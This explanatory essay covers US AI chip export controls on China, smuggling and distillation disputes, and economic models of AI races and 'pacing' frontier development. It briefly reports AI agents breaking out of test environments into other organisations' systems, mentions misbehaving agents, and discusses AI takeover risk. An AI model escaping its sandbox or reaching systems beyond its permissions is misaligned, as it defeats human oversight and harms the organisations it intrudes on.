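In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

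Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover them. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI chips from sitting idle.

Policy then became less consistent. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Until late 2025, officials by default refused licences to ship the best chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*). Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that this upended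 a longstanding bipartisan consensus.

The controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so Chinese companies could use American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the limit is only about 760 H100s. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. However, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the rule exempts American companies in those countries if they file monthly reports.

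Congress may soon go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three bills on chips, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out what they would do:

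- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor their stocks.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

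The Blackwell ban has become shorter. In January a House committee approved a ban of at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026). When the three bills were added to the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

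*2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the fullest argument for tightening controls now. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by 2028 and describes two ways the competition could stand by then.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so when an American company releases a major new model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the United States has left the gaps open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also sell cheap data centres around the world, using Chinese chips that China can spare because it has American chips at home.

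Anthropic considers compute the most important input to AI, and the United States and its allies have far more of it than China. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up partly through talent, but also by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models. If the United States stopped these practices, Chinese developers would have to rely on their own much smaller supply of compute.

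The argument for acting quickly is that an advantage in AI compounds. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and AI now does a growing share of that research. Anthropic therefore thinks a lead in compute can turn into a lasting lead in AI. It says 2026 may turn out to have been America's "breakaway opportunity" and warns that the opportunity may not last long.

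Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and it needs the same scarce chips they want to buy. These interests are no reason to dismiss its argument, because outsiders can check much of it, including the figures for chip production. The lead of 12 to 24 months is the hardest part to check because Anthropic gives no calculation for it.

The arithmetic at the start of this section gives a rough estimate of the slowdown required. If the lead was six months in mid-2026, Chinese progress would have to be 17% slower than American progress over the next two years for the lead to reach 12 months by mid-2028, and 38% slower for it to reach 24 months. Neither figure is absurd, but 38% would be a big effect for rules that have so far left Chinese developers close behind.

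Anthropic also says that AI competition has no finish line. This is hard to reconcile with a plan built around 2028, because a decades-long contest gives China time to replace the chips it can't buy. The plan works only if the lead compounds or matters most in the next few years.

### Why the date matters so much

Export controls take time to work because they stop new sales but leave the follower with the chips it already has. Meanwhile, the follower starts building its own.

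Suppose chips last four years and Birch has bought 10 units from abroad every year, so it has 40 units and would stay at that level without controls. At the start of year 1, its supplier's government bans further sales. Birch makes 1 unit of its own chips that year. After that, its output either doubles every year or grows by 1 unit a year.

| End of year | Birch's chips without controls | With controls, output doubles | With controls, output grows by 1 |
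|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 40 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 40 | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 14 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 18 |

In the first year, Birch loses less than a quarter of its chips. The ban does the most damage in year 4, when the last imported chips wear out. If Birch's output doubles each year, it has more chips by year 6 than it would have had without the ban. If output grows by only 1 unit a year, Birch doesn't get back to 40 until year 12.

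A government should therefore favor this policy if it expects the decisive moment in year 3 or 4. If it expects that moment in year 10, it should first ask how fast Birch can learn to make chips. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, denial also worked better when it started early, at least where AI was speeding up its own development.

The example favors critics of controls in one way, because it assumes that Birch would never have made chips if it could have kept buying them. China was already trying to make its own before the controls, having set out in 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

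If chips work for four years, the last ones that Chinese companies could buy freely before October 2022 would be wearing out about now. But those companies have since bought Nvidia's slower chips, smuggled better ones and rented others abroad, so they never faced the steep decline in the table.

A limit on rental works faster than a ban on sales because it can cut off access to chips that are already running. Data centres that served Chinese customers above the new limit before November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The proposed 18-month Blackwell ban also suits people who expect the decisive period soon. If it started this month, it would last until mid-2028.

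### The case that controls backfire

People who hold the opposing view can still accept that controls have some effect. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of compute harder to get, and he wants to keep restrictions on the most advanced chips and machines. But he thinks controls may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term.

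In this account, two sets of American measures made China's long-standing ambition to be self-sufficient in chips more urgent. During Trump's first term, the United States stopped Huawei from having its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and China could not buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. The controls of 2022 and 2023 then cut off AI chips and more equipment. China's leaders made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole supply chain, including chipmaking machines. Chinese AI developers had little reason to use worse chips while they could buy Nvidia's. After the controls, they began working with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker, to make their software run well on Chinese hardware.

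Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls, and that there is little evidence the programmes will threaten the American lead. Both sides can be right about the history. China would have spent heavily anyway, but its chip makers also needed demanding customers who would report faults and adapt their software, and the controls gave them those customers.

The other drawback is that controls reduce American influence over AI developers. Most developers write software for Nvidia's chips using its programming tools, CUDA, which makes it expensive to switch to other chips. This lock-in, like the one in Arthur's model, gives the United States some hold over developers everywhere. Controls push a large group of skilled developers off that system. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the centre of AI development could move from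 the United States to China as Chinese chips and open-weight models spread together. The United States would then find it harder to threaten to withhold chips, because fewer people would depend on them.

Selling chips again might not win this influence back. Washington had allowed some H200 sales since December 2025, but Forkast reports that in May 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence. A Chinese developer that has seen Washington ban chips, allow them and threaten to ban them again has good reason to keep a domestic supplier.

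Large sales would help China right away. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government would have to value future influence very highly to give up that much time in a race it expected to end soon.

### How far Chinese chips have replaced American ones

Chinese chip makers have won their home market. Nvidia had at least 90% of it before 2023. Chan cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Chinese chips at 41% in 2025, with Huawei making about half of those sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue was on course to rise by 60% in 2026, and that Huang put Nvidia's share at zero.

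But market share is a poor measure of how much computing power China has. Huawei could supply every chip sold in China and still not meet demand.

Estimates of output look much worse for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' generous projection, which Anthropic also uses, puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to TrendForce, the 2026 figure assumes two million Huawei AI chips, while Chan expects production of Huawei's newest chip to reach 750,000 this year. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

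Epoch AI reaches a similar result starting from the supply of high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output of computing power is therefore about 0.5% of Nvidia's. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte rises to nine times, which leaves Huawei at about 1%. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied that year, it would still reach only about 11%.

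The argument about substitution is hard to settle from these figures because China is replacing the memory it can't buy quite quickly, but Huawei's gain against Nvidia is tiny because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing methods by stacking the parts of a chip vertically, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the advanced machine that ASML can't sell to China, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

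Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects China to be able to make more AI chips than it needs by 2028, according to Forkast. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to get worse, because Chinese demand for compute is growing exponentially. Both forecasts could be right only if the two organizations define demand differently. A company that can't get enough good chips may plan smaller projects and order fewer, so its orders may understate how many chips it would use if they were available.

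Actual data centres fit the lower estimates better. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is among China's largest, but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage is in chips, and Huawei's best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the two countries, but China would probably have built something bigger if it had enough chips.

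Chinese developers say much the same. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI Overwatch Act, quotes Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, as saying that America's advantage in compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. Developers who want more chips have a motive to exaggerate the gap, but the output estimates suggest that they aren't exaggerating much.

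Huawei's chips are still good enough to be useful. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a model is easier to move to new hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. The food delivery company Meituan says it has trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of several such claims that Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

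Even if Huawei's chips are used only to run models, not train them, they weaken the export controls, because each Huawei chip that DeepSeek uses to serve customers frees an American chip for training.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The output estimates leave out the American chips that China gets by other means. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. They are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, helped smuggle Nvidia products there, which the company denies. Huang told senators in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

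In an opinion article, Pensalwar puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Huawei expects its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026. These figures suggest that smuggling could matter nearly as much as a year of Huawei's production, though they aren't directly comparable because smuggled chips may cost more and came in over a longer period.

Renting chips is harder to measure and was legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on American chips in South-East Asia. It also cites statements by American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips.

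If China's best models depend on American chips, they are poor evidence that China can manage without them, and closing the gaps in the controls could slow it a good deal. But Washington has had four years to close those gaps. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, reports that the American lead in models has narrowed since 2022. Nobody knows how much it would have narrowed without controls. A fair test of denying China chips would need controls that people mostly obey, and the rental rule is only weeks old.

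### The dispute over distillation

A Chinese developer can also gain from American chips without using them, by training its own model on the answers of a stronger model built with those chips (distillation). It then gets part of the benefit of the owner's research and failed experiments and pays only for the queries.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

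Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but only by contract. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, which suggests the law is now unclear.

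The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan agrees, arguing that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese developers publish original work that American researchers respect.

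If the official is right, chip controls alone can't produce a long lead, because a follower could keep copying each new model soon after its release. Anthropic points out that distillation needs compute too, so a tighter chip supply would limit it. But a copy takes much less compute than the original research. An American company could protect its models better by releasing them later or to fewer customers, but it would lose sales and users.

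### Threatening to sabotage a breakthrough

Export controls slow a rival over years, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a threat that could stop a rival at the last moment. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fear that a state with far superior AI could dominate all others. They expect its rivals to act first. Rivals could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its power supply or computers, and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since data centres are large and vulnerable, every major power could sabotage every other's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each state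 expects sabotage, none should gain by rushing for dominance.

Unlike export controls, this strategy can be used by a follower, because a state doesn't need the best chips to damage a rival's. The state also doesn't have to act years before anyone knows when the decisive moment will come, provided it can recognise that moment when it arrives.

The main objection is that a country or company probably can't tell how close its rival is to a breakthrough. Satellites can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile silo, but the images don't show what the computers inside are training or how well it is going. A breakthrough might also come from a better method on ordinary hardware.

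Suppose that one in 20 large training runs is a bid for dominance, and that a state's spy agency correctly flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 100 runs, it would flag four dangerous ones and between nine and ten harmless ones. If the state attacked every project its agency flagged, about 70% of its attacks would hit projects that posed no such threat, and each attack could start a war. The state could wait for better evidence, but then it might act too late.

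The leader would also be unsure which projects would provoke an attack, so it might avoid harmless work or mistakenly go ahead with work that provokes one. It could hide its work or spread it over many sites, which would make spying on it even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other what they would do at each stage of a crisis, and to allow some inspection of AI projects. That would help, but states that trusted each other enough to open their data centres might be able to agree on limits without threatening attacks.

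Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a bomb doesn't destroy what the researchers have learned. If the rival could rebuild in a few months, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, at growing risk, to keep it from finishing.

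## The case for spending a lead on safety

An actor that is six months ahead could spend four of those months testing its technology and fixing faults, and still finish two months before its rival. On this view, a lead is worth having mainly because the leader can spend it on safety. But a leader that fears its rival may rush anyway, and economists have tried to work out when this would happen.

### Races in which failure harms everyone

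A firm that fails in a patent race loses its own money, but some technologies could harm everybody if the winner gets them wrong. The usual example is AI that its developers can't control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early and influential model of a race to build such a technology.

Each team in the model has some ability and gives up part of it to take precautions. The team with the most ability left over wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of precautions, which runs from 0 to 1. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, winning safely is worth 1, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

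Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and it takes precautions of *s*. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own precautions to just under *s* − Δ, which is then all it could expect to earn. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead without losing the race. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity *e* is 1, meaning each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%.

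The teams in this model never decide whether to race at all. Later models add that decision.

### How the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI does what its owner wants and is worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. The state that deploys and the state that doesn't can expect

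Leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The cost of disaster is the same in both lines, because staying out doesn't protect the follower. Subtracting one from the other gives

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

and *D* has gone. As in an ordinary preemption race, each state moves as soon as leading beats following, and the size of the disaster has no effect on when that happens.

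The table shows what this means if the winner takes everything (*S* is 0), π is 80% and *I* is 8.

| Cost of disaster to each state | Racing states deploy if AGI is worth more than | The leader gains from deploying if AGI is worth more than | The two states together gain if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

Suppose AGI is worth 20 and a disaster would mean a loss of 100. The leader's expected loss is 12 and the follower's is 20, so each state would rather deploy than let the other do so. Tan calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the *suicide region*. In this example it runs from 10 to 35, and a worse disaster would widen it.

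Nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make it more reluctant to attack.

The cancellation depends on what happens when a state waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys immediately, at the same risk. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 12. And if the rival used the extra time for safety research and deployed later, with a higher chance of success π′, the comparison (ignoring interest) would become

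Leader − Follower = π*V* − *I* − (π′ − π)*D*

If waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, the net gain from moving now becomes −2 in the example, so the state would wait. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000, the net gain would be −92. A larger disaster therefore does deter the state from moving now if waiting makes the disaster less likely.

The same term can also give a state a reason to hurry. If the state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to lower the risk of disaster. Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium*. In the example it is worth 10, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If two states each thought they were the more careful one, both would rush. Tan points to AI executives who justify racing by saying they need to get ahead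 of less careful rivals.

### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful result with another model. Two countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both have an expected loss of *c*.

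When its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. Mutual caution is therefore stable if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, so the gain from accelerating alone is 20. With a *c* of 30, a country can expect:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It is cautious | 60 | 10 |
| It accelerates | 50 | 30 |

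If both countries are cautious, neither gains by accelerating. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, so mutual racing is also stable. With a *c* of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both held back.

The right-hand column shows Tan's cancellation. Once the rival is accelerating, a country gains 20 by joining in, whether *c* is 30 or 3,000. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues look at countries that can still choose. It is hard to tell which assumption fits the United States and China. Both have companies trying to build AGI, but Chinese policymakers seem more interested in spreading AI through industry, so it would be rash to assume that nothing could persuade them to hold back.

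Holding back can make sense even when a rival races, if two racers are more dangerous than one. In the example, the second racer would have to add more than 20 to the expected cost for holding back to be the better choice. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds nothing, but name this added danger as a possible extension.

The paper also considers a version played over many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Countries can then restrain themselves even with a *c* of 10, provided that caution brings better returns in the meantime, for instance through more reliable products. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the returns from caution need to be higher by only 1.1 a round, compared with 10 if the chance is 50%.

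### What a leader needs to know

A leader needs to know it has a lead before it can safely spend it. Tan argues that reliable monitoring could show that a rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time. The leader could then ignore the race and decide based on its own costs and benefits. In the example, it would wait until AGI was worth 35 instead of 10.

However, monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, because a follower that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the prize to make coming second less frightening. In the example, a share of about 42% would keep both states from deploying until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

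A large enough penalty for unsafe deployment would have the same effect. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each state, and accepts that nobody could put up that much money in advance. A smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

### How far rivals push before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms in this position. In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. Advancing the frontier creates the risk of disaster, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning from what they have built.

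At any moment, a firm weighs the increase in profits from further progress against the chance of losing everything. If another month of progress would raise profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the upper limit of the race is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. At that point either firm can safely stop first, because the other will see this and stop too. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

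The gap between the limits can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 a year and grows by about half every year. With the values used in the paper's charts, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of disaster by then. Two competitors could continue for as long as 3.5 years, which would raise that chance to 78%.

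The upper limit disappears if firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The first firm to stop then falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster strikes. If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can initially make things worse, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

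### When the leader waits for safety to catch up

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't slow down or start again. A later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets them choose any speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, but during that time it can strike even if both firms have paused.

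A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the risk above the safety level is a constant λ a year, racing is better for both only when λ is smaller than that. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, which is more. This produces three cases, shown here for an α of 2 and a β of 1:

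| Speed of safety research | Only racing is stable | Both racing and pacing are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the firms' top speed | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 90% of the firms' top speed | λ below 0.1 | λ from 0.1 to 0.2 | λ above 0.2 |

Unlike in Tan's model, a bigger risk produces restraint, because a leader that slows down makes everyone safer even if its rival doesn't slow down. Faster safety research also helps, since firms give up less by keeping pace with it.

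When pacing works in this model, the leader spends its whole lead. It waits at the safety level while the follower races to catch up, and then both continue at the speed of safety research. Whether the leader waits can depend on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, a leader that expects its rival to keep racing would lose about 1.5% of its value by waiting, so it doesn't wait.

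Pacing also has to start before the frontier is far above the safety level. After that, waiting means giving up too much growth and staying exposed for too long, so the firms keep racing. Secrecy makes pacing harder too, because a firm that can hide a new model for months can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is moderate, firms keep pacing only if that delay is short.

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier.

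### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about AI that does AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the letter's reasoning in August. It found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating their own research, but thought the effect on the speed of progress and the resulting dangers were much less certain. Epoch AI's tests, for example, showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. IFP still wanted the government to prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres.

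In September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

*Pacing* means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes it from a pause, in which progress stops and later resumes, perhaps in worse conditions. A government that paces AI can speed up or slow down progress as safety requires. Leicht complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, so opponents can attack plans nobody has proposed, and supporters can promise benefits no plan would deliver.

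IFP suggests that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If companies began doing that research, the government would give them incentives to move people and compute into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

To prepare for this, IFP makes 23 proposals that it thinks would be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. Seven would extend the American lead, for example through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. IFP therefore treats slowing China as a way to buy time for safety.

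Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a more specific plan. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use that time to negotiate something more lasting.

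### Forethought's case that America can afford it

Most American opponents of pacing worry about China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing would improve safety and examines how it would affect national security. Parrack concludes that the security risk looks acceptable, because America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in models.

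Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1, near the top of the range of recent estimates. The leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability, because running more experiments at once doesn't speed up everything.

These figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. If a Chinese lab used all its compute for research, an American lab would have these choices:

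| Share of its compute spent on research | Research compute compared with the Chinese lab | Research speed compared with the Chinese lab | Compute left for safety, security and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | None |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | Equal | Equal | 71% |

In the middle row, the American lab would pull further ahead while spending a lot on safety.

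Parrack also argues that pacing might slow progress only a little. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security. Unless they do, China could steal much of their lead overnight.

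The estimate of research speed deserves some caution. If an American lab's research were 1.9 times as fast and nothing else mattered, its lead would grow by nearly 11 months every year. Yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, presumably in large part because of copying. So the advantage in the table depends on stopping much of the copying, or on compute mattering more as AI does more of the research. Parrack expects compute to matter more and wants better security, but neither has yet produced a steadily growing lead.

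### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections, all of which concern the compute advantage.

China might pool its compute when the United States can't. A single Chinese project would have more compute than the leading American lab if China's leading lab now has less than 29% of the country's total. Under the square-root rule, though, four times the compute only doubles research speed. If the United States pooled its compute too, a 9 to 1 advantage would make its research about three times as fast as China's. But American AI companies compete fiercely and might not combine until China was already catching up.

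Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. If China's compute doubled, an American lab would need 57% of its own compute, instead of 29%, to match a Chinese lab's research. Parrack answers that China would need years to close the compute lead with its own chips, and that pacing wouldn't stop America from building more data centres in the meantime. But large purchases of American chips could close the lead much faster. A government that wants to pace AI therefore has a strong reason not to loosen its chip controls at the same time.

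The remaining worry is that the United States might misjudge its speed and let China pull ahead. Parrack points out that if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them. It could set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and have plenty left for the economy. The ratio could rise to 17 to one if China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, since the United States would have 8.5 units left for every 0.5 in China.

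The strongest of the three objections to Parrack's argument is that having more models helps only if they are similar in quality to the other side's. If China's models were improving themselves and became far better, many weaker American models might not hold them off. The United States might also notice too late, since developers often use their best models internally before they release them.

### Whether a lead of months is too thin to spend

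Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He added that the effort to stay ahead shouldn't come at the expense of safety. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months.

A six-month lead allows little delay. Suppose the leader and the follower each make 12 steps of progress a year, and the follower is six steps behind. If the leader slows to six steps a year, the follower catches up after one year. If it slows to nine, the follower catches up after two. Either way, the leader has given up six months of progress at its original pace. Larsen and Dean want a year's delay and doubt that even a year would be enough, so the present lead is too short for their plan unless China slows down too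 or America uses its extra compute to stay ahead.

If the US slows down, China might slow down too, without meaning to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies had less advanced models, Chinese companies would have less to steal and weaker models to distil. Suppose that half of the follower's 12 steps a year come from copying, and that copying falls in proportion to the leader's progress. When the leader slows to six steps a year, the follower slows to nine. The lead then lasts two years instead of one and allows 12 months' worth of delay.

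AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that America can slow down without losing its lead, but that it needs to work seriously to make China show similar restraint. Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misjudge China's capabilities. *America First*, an essay from after the July letter, raises the possibility of pacing without an agreement, on the grounds that one is necessary only if China could otherwise overtake the US.

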